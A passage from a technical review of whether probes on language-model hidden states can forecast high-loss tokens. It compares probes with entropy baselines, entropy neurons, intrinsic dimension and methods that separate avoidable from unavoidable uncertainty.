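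Fu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Think-at-Hard*, trained a predictor closer to a high-loss probe. Their system is a looped transformer, which can run the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. A second pass corrects some predictions but makes others wrong (8.7% and 2.1% of predictions in one test), so they trained a small network to decide which tokens get one. The network reads hidden states from an early, a middle and the final layer, and its training label is whether a reference model's top guess was wrong after a single pass.

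When this network decided which tokens got a second pass, the system skipped that pass on 93% of tokens and scored 3.8 to 4.4 points higher on average than versions that always made it. This is decent evidence that hidden states in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters can predict wrong guesses well enough to be useful. However, a threshold on entropy or top probability might have selected much the same tokens, and a comparison with versions that use a fixed number of passes can't rule that out. Replacing the network with a fitted output score, while keeping the share of second passes the same, would test this possibility.

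### Text features that a probe can read

A probe may also do well by using simple facts about the text. In a byte-level model, the letter after a space is often hard to predict because a new word is starting, while the last letters of a long word are often nearly certain. The hidden state starts from a vector for the current byte, and nanoGPT adds a vector for the position in the window. So a probe can probably detect whether the current byte is a space and how much context the model has had.

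A rule that flags every byte after a space, without using a language model, could beat output entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.656. As an invented example, suppose one byte in five follows a space, and half of those bytes are high-loss, compared with one in eight of the others. The base rate is then 20%, and the rule flags half of the high-loss bytes and 12.5% of the ordinary ones, for an AUROC of 0.69. daviskeene notes that the experiment doesn't control for position in the window.

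In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to warn of repetition loops in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every looping answer ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, so a trivial rule that checked only whether an answer had reached the limit had an almost perfect AUROC for separating looping answers from healthy ones. The rule was useless as a warning because it fired after the loop had used all the available tokens.

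De Negri and colleagues then measured whether the first alarm came before the loop began, at a threshold set to raise false alarms on about 5% of healthy answers. On Apertus and Llama, the probes' first alarm came before most loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. On Mistral it mostly came too late. None of six untrained baselines, including entropy averaged over recent tokens, gave early warning much more often than random alarms did. These results, averaged over three seeds, favour the probes and show that hidden states can forecast looping. But models repeat themselves with high confidence, so a loop consists largely of low-loss tokens, and the experiment doesn't show that hidden states can forecast high loss.

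For the Shakespeare model, the deciding control is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the position in the window and the last few bytes. If it also reached about 0.78, the practical finding that other signals can beat entropy would stand. But hidden states would not be needed to beat it, and the claim that the model has uncertainty beyond its output would lose its support.

A second control uses a model with random weights. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), which studies whether probes can identify a text's genre, trained the same probes on a version of Mistral-7B with all its parameters randomized. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its hidden states still depend on the text. To apply this control to token loss, a researcher would take the labels from the trained model and the hidden states from the random one. The probe's AUROC would then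 come from features of the text that remain detectable after passing through random layers.

Hidden states may also record how hard the text has been so far. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) searches hidden states separately for the entropy of the next token, the surprise of the token just read, and running averages of both. A probe could forecast high loss from those running averages, so the simple classifier should include the average loss over the last few tokens as an input.

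### Question difficulty in a looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives a detailed example in which simple features account for a probe's advantage. The label again applies to the whole answer and records whether the model's final answer to a logic question is correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe reads hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only answers that haven't stated a conclusion by that point.

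| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

On the first set, hidden states added 0.243 to the AUROC, a larger gain than in DOWSING. On the second set, they added 0.153 over a baseline of log-probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was which answer option is correct. A real forecaster wouldn't know this, so the baseline is stricter than any that could be used in practice.

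The last row also differs in method, because Kirin compressed only the hidden states before fitting the classifier. This fixed a fault in the first two rows, where Kirin had compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together. With 24,576 hidden-state values and only a few baseline features, the baseline features kept almost no weight, and the combined classifier scored the same as the hidden states alone. The same fault is worth checking for whenever entropy is added to a hidden state of hundreds of numbers.

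Kirin then held difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for log-probabilities and question features. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond difficulty, but that information was also in the visible text, since a simple word-frequency classifier reading the same 48 tokens got 75%. The probe got 53% on grade-school maths problems and 57% on a second version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

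The same idea would make a strong test for token loss. A researcher could group test bytes that have the same preceding byte, a similar position and a similar tail probability, then compute the AUROC using only pairs within a group. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe's lead came from those features, while a value clearly above 0.5 would mean that the hidden states add predictive information beyond them.

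### Better-trained models

The gap may depend on the Shakespeare model being poorly trained. Gollakota and colleagues' theory attributes a loss predictor's advantage to multicalibration failures, and they found almost no advantage on their well-fitted models. An undertrained byte model probably has many such failures that even a linear probe can find, and a model trained longer on more text should have fewer.

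Results from larger models show that hidden states can contain information missing from the usual confidence scores, but they don't show that this information forecasts loss. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. They trained a linear probe to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones and compared it with six output signals, including peak entropy, mean entropy and the margin between the top two tokens. They then used the same probe to predict a whole-answer outcome: whether the planted error turned a right final answer into a wrong one.

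| Model | Probe, planted error | Best output signal, planted error | Probe, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, but its forecasts of wrong final answers were no better than guessing. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the detection scores. Holding out whole problems changed the scores by at most 0.003, and a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model.

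The output signals were not fitted to the labels, which put at least one of them at a disadvantage. In thinking mode, peak entropy was lower when the context contained an error, so its AUROC was 0.308. A fitted classifier would reverse the sign, which raises the AUROC to 0.692. That is still far below 0.989, so better use of this one signal wouldn't close the gap.

The near-chance results in the last column show that a probe can detect a real problem in the context that output confidence misses, yet fail to predict its consequences. Hidden states may still contain information about the final answer, since Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect planted errors, and one trained on final answers might have done better. The Shakespeare probe avoids this mismatch because daviskeene trained and tested it on the same high-loss label.

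Probes can also still outperform entropy in much larger models when the label comes from outside the model, as they did on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested. Training on next-token loss rewards a model for correcting its estimates of how likely each token is, but doesn't directly reward it for putting low probability on false statements, so probes can keep their lead even when the model is well trained.

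A test of the effect of training should therefore keep the high-loss label and vary the model. One could save the Shakespeare model at several stages of training and plot the probe's lead over tail probability against average test loss. However, Tiny Shakespeare has only a million characters, so the model would start to memorise it if trained too long. The Pythia models would be a better choice because their developers published checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes from millions to billions of parameters. If the probe's lead shrinks towards zero as the models improve, the DOWSING result mostly reflects an undertrained model.

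## Where in the network uncertainty is represented

Probes such as DOWSING's show only a correlation. To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers ablate part of the network, for instance by fixing it at its average value, or steer it by adding a vector to the hidden state. If the output changes, that part has a causal role in the prediction.

A causal effect on the output probabilities explains why a probe might help forecast high-loss tokens. But entropy or tail probability, which are computed from those probabilities, may already capture that effect.

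### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in a block's feedforward network computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2's last block have unusually long vectors that barely affect the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that weren't useful.

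*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) traced the effect of these "entropy neurons" to the final layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its standard deviation before the logits are computed. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 directions have almost no direct effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the parts of the hidden state that do determine the logits. The logits move closer together, much as they would at a higher temperature.

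Halving the logits in the four-word example "So long and thanks for" has this effect:

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.53 | 1.90 |

Entropy rises from 1.21 to 1.34, but the ranking stays the same. At a cut-off of 2.16 nats, "that" also stops being a high-loss token, so entropy neurons can change the labels as well as the forecast.

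To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much, and in some cases most, of the ablation's effect. This is good evidence of a causal role. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, with up to 7 billion parameters. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top prediction.

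A linear probe could easily read the entropy neurons' contribution, since it lies along a few fixed directions. But the output probabilities already reflect that contribution, so reading it would give no extra warning. The contribution also can't explain DOWSING's layer-4 result, because the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied act in the last block.

### Hedging on repeated text

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, labelled 11.2378, works as a hedge. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above the mean, loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly but rose sharply on some that the model got confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes" (the writer seems to have misspelled "mesotherapy"). The neuron's activity there reduced the loss.

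A model can predict repeated text more confidently because attention components called induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues tested 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Loss and entropy both dropped sharply in the second half. Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average activation from the first half lowered second-half entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping entropy higher. Restricting two other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy.

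The researchers also disabled three induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. The neuron's activation then fell almost to its level in the first half. Together, the two interventions suggest that the induction heads increase the neuron's activation, which in turn raises the entropy, at least in this small model. In these artificial sequences the copied token is always right, so the extra entropy only adds to the loss. It can reduce the loss in ordinary text, where a repeated phrase may end differently.

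Later work suggests that entropy neurons sometimes affect which answer a model gives, as well as its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) looks at prompts that conflict with what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons shifted answers slightly towards copying from the prompt, with scores from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. In Phi-1.5, the overall change in where answers came from was in the top 1% of the changes produced by ablating 100 random sets of other neurons.

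Instruction tuning seems to change entropy neurons little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their tuned versions share most of these neurons, and that the measure used to identify them barely differs between versions. Losing the neurons is therefore probably not why many tuned models are more poorly calibrated. But the comparison covers only weights, and the same neurons could be active at different times after tuning.

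### Token-frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next token can still predict that common tokens are more likely than rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia-410M's output had higher entropy, it was closer to the overall token frequencies in the training data, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and distance from those frequencies.

They also identified token-frequency neurons, which control part of this distance by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The researchers again ablated each neuron twice, the second time holding constant the part of the logits that follows log frequency. For five selected neurons, ablation affected the loss less in the second run, so these neurons influence the output partly by adjusting logits according to token frequency.

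One of these neurons moves the output towards the overall token frequencies, but unexpectedly does so by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of neurons with a large effect on rare-token loss emerges during training. Some of these neurons make rare tokens more likely, and others make them less likely. This evidence is also causal, because it comes from measuring the loss after ablating each neuron. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) finds that the neurons that matter most for rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models are scattered. A probe on the whole hidden state may therefore be a safer choice than a search for one "rare token" module.

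Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that individual neurons are the wrong place to look. They found that a single direction in the final hidden state encodes the training data's token frequencies, in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The output probabilities can then be written approximately as

p(token | context) ∝ (overall frequency of the token)^λ × (a factor that depends on the context)

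The exponent λ measures how far the hidden state points in this direction. If a common token is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, the frequency term favours the common token by 100 to 1 at λ = 1 and by 10 to 1 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 the term has no effect, and below 0 it favours the rare token. On this account, a token-frequency neuron matters only to the extent that it writes along this direction.

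Over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest shown, it ended below zero. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up where they spliced in a different article. So λ seems to track how informative the context is, not just its length. They also showed that the direction has a causal effect on the output by rescaling λ while a model was running. Reducing λ improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on grade-school maths problems, while increasing it, or making changes of the same size in random directions, lowered the score.

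λ is available before the next token, so it could be used in a forecast. But averages over 200 passages don't show how well it would rank individual tokens. Since λ comes from the same final vector as the logits, it is also better seen as a summary of the output than as evidence of something the output leaves out.

### Encoded entropy and surprise

*From Simulation to Enaction* starts with eight quantities and looks for them in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B, whereas the neuron studies start with parts of the network and investigate what they do. The quantities include the entropy of the next token, the entropy one step later, and the surprise of the token just read, which is that token's loss.

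For each quantity, the researchers grouped positions into bins by value and averaged the hidden states in each bin. If these averages line up in order along a curve, the hidden state varies systematically with the quantity. They did this for the base model on web text, the instruction-tuned model on the same text, and the tuned model on its own chat answers.

All eight quantities produced ordered curves in all three settings, so hidden states correlate with coming entropy, entropy one step later and recent surprise. However, averaging over a bin removes most of the variation between individual tokens, so the averages can form a neat curve even if the hidden states in different bins overlap so much that a probe would often put them in the wrong bin. The entropy one step later is the most interesting of the eight for forecasting, because the current output distribution doesn't give it directly.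 But neighbouring positions probably have similar entropies, and that alone could produce some of its curve.

The directions of the curves depended mainly on whose text the model was reading. The researchers compared directions at layer 21 of 80 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When the base and tuned models both read web text, the similarity was 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities and 0.07 for the other, the entropy just before the token the model had last read. When the base model read web text and the tuned model read its own answers, the similarity ranged from −0.06 to −0.38 across all eight.

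The researchers kept the tuned model and the chat format the same but replaced the model's answers with ones from a small Qwen model. The directions for the model's own text and for Qwen's were still almost unrelated, so chat formatting doesn't explain the change. It is less clear how well the curves keep their shape, because the appendix gives a shape similarity of at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21, while the main text gives only 0.2 to 0.5. Either way, a linear probe for entropy trained on web text might fail on the model's own text, although the study didn't test such probes.

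The researchers steered the tuned model by pushing its hidden states towards the averages for different levels of upcoming entropy, over a range of 0.93 nats. Output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text, so this representation of entropy seems to correlate with the output without controlling it. Pushing towards higher surprise raised output entropy by roughly as much as the difference in surprise, which suggests that the representation of surprise has a causal role. The contrast is less clear than it looks because the two tests used different layers and steering strengths. Each test also used only about ten contexts per condition.

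The researchers saw the same effect of surprise when they changed the text. They fixed a context, appended tokens of varying probability and measured the entropy at the next position. If H is the entropy before the appended token, S the token's surprise and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly followed

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in all settings. On web text, β was close to zero, so entropy stayed roughly the same after a token about as surprising as expected and rose after a more surprising one. In chat, β was strongly negative, and entropy fell even after a token about as surprising as expected. This experiment alone doesn't show that surprise causes these changes, because an unlikely token can also change what the text is about. The steering results make it more plausible that surprise is the cause.

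The hidden state used by a high-loss probe contains information about the loss just incurred, and the model's output already partly responds to that loss.

### The intrinsic dimension of a prompt

Uncertainty may also show up in how a text's hidden states spread out. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because there are only two independent directions to move along its surface. Similarly, the hidden states of a prompt's tokens may each have thousands of coordinates but together vary in far fewer independent directions.

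*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated this dimension from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as r to the power d. Going from a point's second-nearest neighbour to its fourth-nearest then multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. The method finds the value of d that best fits the measured ratios across all tokens in the prompt.

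The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was typically around ten. It peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher when they shuffled the tokens.

Prompts with a higher dimension had a higher average loss. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers onwards. For OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation reached 0.69 or 0.73, depending on how many neighbours the estimate used.

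Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the last layer. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, so the two have almost the same dimension (a correlation of 0.98). In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of the logits in turn correlated at 0.6 with the prompt's average entropy, which was close to its average loss. They also give a toy model in which the next-token probabilities are drawn at random, with every possible distribution over D tokens equally likely. The expected entropy is then

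1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1

This entropy rises with dimension, from 1.93 nats for D = 10 to 2.60 for D = 20. Real logits don't necessarily behave this way. The middle layers also don't fit the explanation neatly. When the researchers decoded Llama's hidden states into provisional predictions around layer 20, higher dimension correlated with lower entropy in those predictions, at about −0.5. They don't explain why.

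Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, studied a much larger collection of 172,750 human and machine-written texts. Unlike Viswanathan and colleagues, they found that dimension was essentially uncorrelated with both entropy and loss once they controlled for text length. They argue that a context where several synonyms would fit can have high entropy without the hidden states spreading in more directions. Length can't explain Viswanathan and colleagues' result, since all their prompts were equally long. But the two groups used different estimators and texts, and Pedashenko and colleagues compared dimension with entropy only at the last layer, so the correlation may depend on those choices.

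Neither result shows that dimension has a causal effect on loss, and neither is a forecast for individual tokens. The dimension estimate is a single number per prompt and is reliable only for prompts of about 500 tokens or more. It is also computed from the hidden states of the same tokens whose losses it is compared with, so a forecast based on it would use information about the tokens it was meant to predict. A valid test would estimate the dimension from the first part of a text and check whether it predicts losses in the rest.

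### Sparse-autoencoder features and raw hidden states

The hidden state is hard to interpret because each of its numbers can help represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active "features" out of a much larger set. People can describe many of these features in words, so a forecast built on them might be easier to understand than one built on the raw numbers.

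Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), using GPT-2 Small and 300 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 79.7% right. They trained logistic regressions to predict its errors from hidden states at layer 8, averaged over the prompt's last three tokens. Because the answer is a single name, labeling it right or wrong is close to applying the wrong-guess rule to one token, though the label doesn't measure loss.

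| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Strongest single feature | 0.839 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw hidden state (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw hidden state did as well as all the features together. The gap of 0.004 is much smaller than the standard deviation across test folds, which was about 0.02. The autoencoder made the signal easier to describe but did not improve prediction.

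The strongest feature's label, "cryptographic keys", was also misleading, because the feature was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. A rule that flags the word "keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes, for an AUROC of 0.838, almost the same as the feature's 0.839.

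Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no evidence that the feature causes the failures. Removing it from the hidden states lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt, rather than raising it. Several features together, or an earlier layer, might still be responsible. When they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of "keys" prompts, but a different feature was strongest in four of the five runs.

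In the audit, errors on this task were easy to predict from the hidden state (AUROC 0.929), though much of that predictability comes from one word in the prompt. The audit didn't compare the hidden state with output entropy or the probability of the top guess, so it doesn't show that the output probabilities would have failed to predict the same errors.

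## Avoidable and unavoidable loss

High loss on a token is sometimes unavoidable. No predictor with the same context could be sure that "Philippa" comes after "My sister's name is", but a better model would put nearly all its probability on "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in". A forecast of high loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, though more training or a stronger model would help only in the second.

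### Splitting expected loss

Let q(v) be the true probability that token v comes next in some context, and p(v) the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss in that context is

−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v) + Σ q(v) ln(q(v) / p(v))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss on average, so it is unavoidable. The second sum, the avoidable loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Researchers call the corresponding kinds of uncertainty aleatoric (unavoidable) and epistemic (avoidable).

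In each of these invented cases, the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens:

| Context | True distribution | Average loss | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She painted the door" | the same ten colours, 0.1 each | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| "Vänern is the largest lake in" | "Sweden", always | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| A choice between two of the ten tokens | 0.5 each | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

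The three output distributions have the same shape, so their entropies, margins and tail probabilities are equal. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, states more generally that neither likelihood nor token entropy alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The loss is 2.30 in both the door and lake examples, so a forecaster that could distinguish them would be no better at predicting high loss. The distinction would still help in deciding what to do next, such as whether to consult a stronger model.

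Avoidable loss doesn't require poor calibration either. Suppose a model answers many questions like the one about Vänern by spreading its probability evenly over ten countries, and each candidate is right a tenth of the time. The model is then calibrated on these questions. A model trained on more geography could avoid the loss, but if this model's hidden states contain nothing about which country is right, a probe has no error to exploit in the sense of Gollakota and colleagues' theorem.

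The split between avoidable and unavoidable loss applies to averages and can't be determined from a single token's loss. In the earlier example, the model gave "physician" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. If the word really follows 5% of the time, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 3.00 on it. If it follows 1% of the time, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 4.61, which is worse than the model's. Researchers can't measure the true frequency because nearly every long context occurs only once, so they need a stand-in for the true distribution.

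### Three tokens with the same loss

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Norm Truncation*, give three examples of targets that have equal loss for different reasons. The target "house" is only one of several plausible words after "I live in a", along with "hotel", "building" and "mansion". The model is too early in training to have a sensible distribution for the word after "I am confused by the". After "Capital of Maryland is", the training text wrongly continues with "Baltimore", while the model gives a higher probability to the correct answer, Annapolis.

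To tell such cases apart, they use the error norm, the length of the difference between the model's distribution and one that puts all its probability on the target:

error norm = √((1 − p(target))² + Σ p(v)²), summed over every other token v

Suppose each target has a probability of 0.1:

| Target | Where the other 0.9 goes | Loss | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "house" | nine alternatives at 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
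| "answer" | spread thinly over 50,000 tokens | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| "Baltimore" | all on "Annapolis" | 2.30 | 1.27 |

Removing high-loss tokens from training would discard all three, while a cut-off on the error norm can discard "Baltimore" and keep the other two. In 300 news summaries annotated for unsupported content, Li and colleagues found that the error norm separated unsupported tokens from the rest more clearly than loss did. When they removed 60% of the sentences from a translation data set, choosing them by error norm instead of loss raised the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 0.88 points.

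But the error norm measures only how far the model's prediction was from the text. If the text correctly had "Annapolis" and the model put 0.9 on "Baltimore", the error norm would again be 1.27, so it can't show whether the data or the model is wrong. It is also an oracle signal, so it can help clean training data but can't forecast loss.

A better model doesn't have lower loss on every token. For example, a model that was surer of "Annapolis" would have higher loss on the wrong target, "Baltimore".

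### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to identify avoidable uncertainty before seeing the next token. They assumed that a much larger model is closer to the true distribution. Where a small model is uncertain and the larger one is nearly certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Where both are uncertain, they call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". Unlike a high-loss label, this label doesn't depend on the target token.

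They used open models from 2023, mainly LLaMA with 7 billion parameters as the small model and the 30- or 65-billion-parameter version as the large one. The text came mostly from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. Run both models over the text and record their entropies at every position.
2. Keep positions where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits (1.39 to 2.08 nats).
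3. Keep those where the large model's entropy is either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. These are the two classes.
4. Discard tokens until the classes are equally large after each preceding token, so a probe can't succeed by learning, for instance, that uncertainty usually follows a full stop.

They then trained linear probes on the small model's hidden states, mostly from a middle layer. They trained them only on Wikipedia and also tested them on code, European Parliament proceedings and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The figures are AUROCs:

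| Small and large model | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The entropy threshold scores poorly partly because step 2 removes most of the variation in the small model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore also retrained the small model's output layer to imitate the large model, and used the entropy of the new output. This raised the baseline to between 0.63 and 0.75, still well below the probes' scores.

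A linear probe on the last layer of LLaMA 7B scored 0.90 with the 30B labels, but this doesn't show that the model's output lacks the same information. A classifier given every logit separately could in principle do about as well. It could learn that the model is usually missing a fact when the ten most likely tokens are all countries, and that the choice is usually open when they are all colours. Entropy can't reflect that difference because it doesn't depend on which tokens are likely.

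Some of the signal may come from simple text features. In Pythia-1.4B, probes on the first layer performed well, although probes on a middle layer did better. Ahdritz and colleagues regard the first-layer result as a loose upper limit on how well a probe could do using only shallow cues. The probes' transfer to other kinds of text is better evidence that they learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia, at least for LLaMA.

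They also tested earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The linear probe scored 0.91 on an early checkpoint, 0.76 about halfway through training and 0.86 at the end, so its score didn't steadily decline as the model improved. But each checkpoint had its own set of test tokens, and the label was the large model's confidence, so these results don't establish how training affects forecasts of high loss.

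### Results without the balanced test set

The high scores depend on step 3, which removes every position where the large model is moderately uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept those positions and divided the classes at 1 bit, the linear probe's AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83. Near 1 bit, classifiers were right about half the time.

The equal class sizes are also artificial, because within the band of 2 to 3 bits the large model is seldom much more certain than the small one. In ordinary text, where the classes are not balanced, the detectors would miss most of the avoidable uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the large model's entropy and flagging positions where the prediction was below 1 bit. A small neural network found 14% of the positions where the entropy was actually that low, and 70% of the positions it flagged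 were correct. A linear model found only 2%. Giving the rare cases more weight in training raised the network's share to 27%, but then only about half of the positions it flagged were correct.

### The repetition test

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs no larger model and no training. It assumes that a hint will change a model's prediction when the model lacks a fact, but should not when the text could reasonably continue in several ways.

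For the context "Vänern is the largest lake in", the test takes the model's most likely next tokens. For each one, such as "Finland", it builds a prompt from a hint (the context completed with that token), a document separator, and the original context again, then measures the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. If at least one hint makes the entropy fall sharply, the test classifies the original uncertainty as epistemic. The hint doesn't have to be true, because the test measures only whether the model copies it.

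A small transformer trained on artificial questions behaved as the idea predicts. The first bit of each question indicated whether its answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. For the fixed questions, the model copied answers from its context, even wrong ones, but it ignored them for the random questions.

The test had modest results on real text. Its AUROC was 0.71 for LLaMA 7B with labels from the 30B model, compared with 0.56 for the small model's entropy. For LLaMA 30B with labels from the 65B model, it was 0.61. The test failed on Pythia, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, because Pythia models tend to copy whatever is in the context. Removing the separator lowered the AUROC for LLaMA 7B to 0.56. Because the method is so sensitive to formatting, it probably needs to be checked again for every model family.

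### Whether a confident model marks what is knowable

All these scores measure agreement with a larger model. Several kinds of token can get the wrong label:

- **Both models lack the fact.** In one Wikipedia article, LLaMA 30B was uncertain partway through a person's dates of birth and death. A date of death is a fixed fact, but the token counts as aleatoric-like. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this class is a "catch-all" that also includes shared ignorance and mixtures of both kinds of uncertainty.
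- **The larger model is confidently wrong.** If it gives "Finland" a probability of 0.99 after the sentence about Vänern, its entropy is close to zero. The label correctly marks the answer as knowable, but only by luck, and a user who consulted the larger model would get a false answer. The same confidence after "She painted the door" would wrongly turn an open choice into a fact.
- **The larger model has memorised the passage.** It can then be certain of a token that nobody could infer from the context. Using recent articles reduces this problem but can't exclude repeated phrases.

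A larger reference model would have fewer gaps in its knowledge but might memorise more text, so a larger model doesn't guarantee better labels. In these experiments, using the 30B or 65B model made little difference. Probes trained on labels from one and tested on labels from the other lost only a few points. This shows that the two sets of labels are similar, but doesn't establish that either is correct.

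Labels based on known facts would be a stronger test. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build them from Wikidata, a public database. For example, a question about who wrote a given book has one answer, while a request for a book by a given author may have many. They gave up because their prompts weren't varied enough and the models often didn't respond as intended.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) deliberately made models less knowledgeable, by unlearning or by disabling parts of the network, and trained confidence probes on the result. These probes improved on an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguous questions did so in 8. This is weak evidence that ambiguity and missing knowledge leave different traces in hidden states, because the gap is only three settings and the task is answering questions, not predicting running text. *Query-Level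 Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model knows enough to answer a question. It avoids having to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge by assuming that well-curated questions contain little ambiguity, and it concedes that fully separating the two is difficult.

### Loss measured against a reference model

Once the target token is known, a researcher can compare two models' losses instead of their entropies. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, use this comparison to choose training tokens:

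excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

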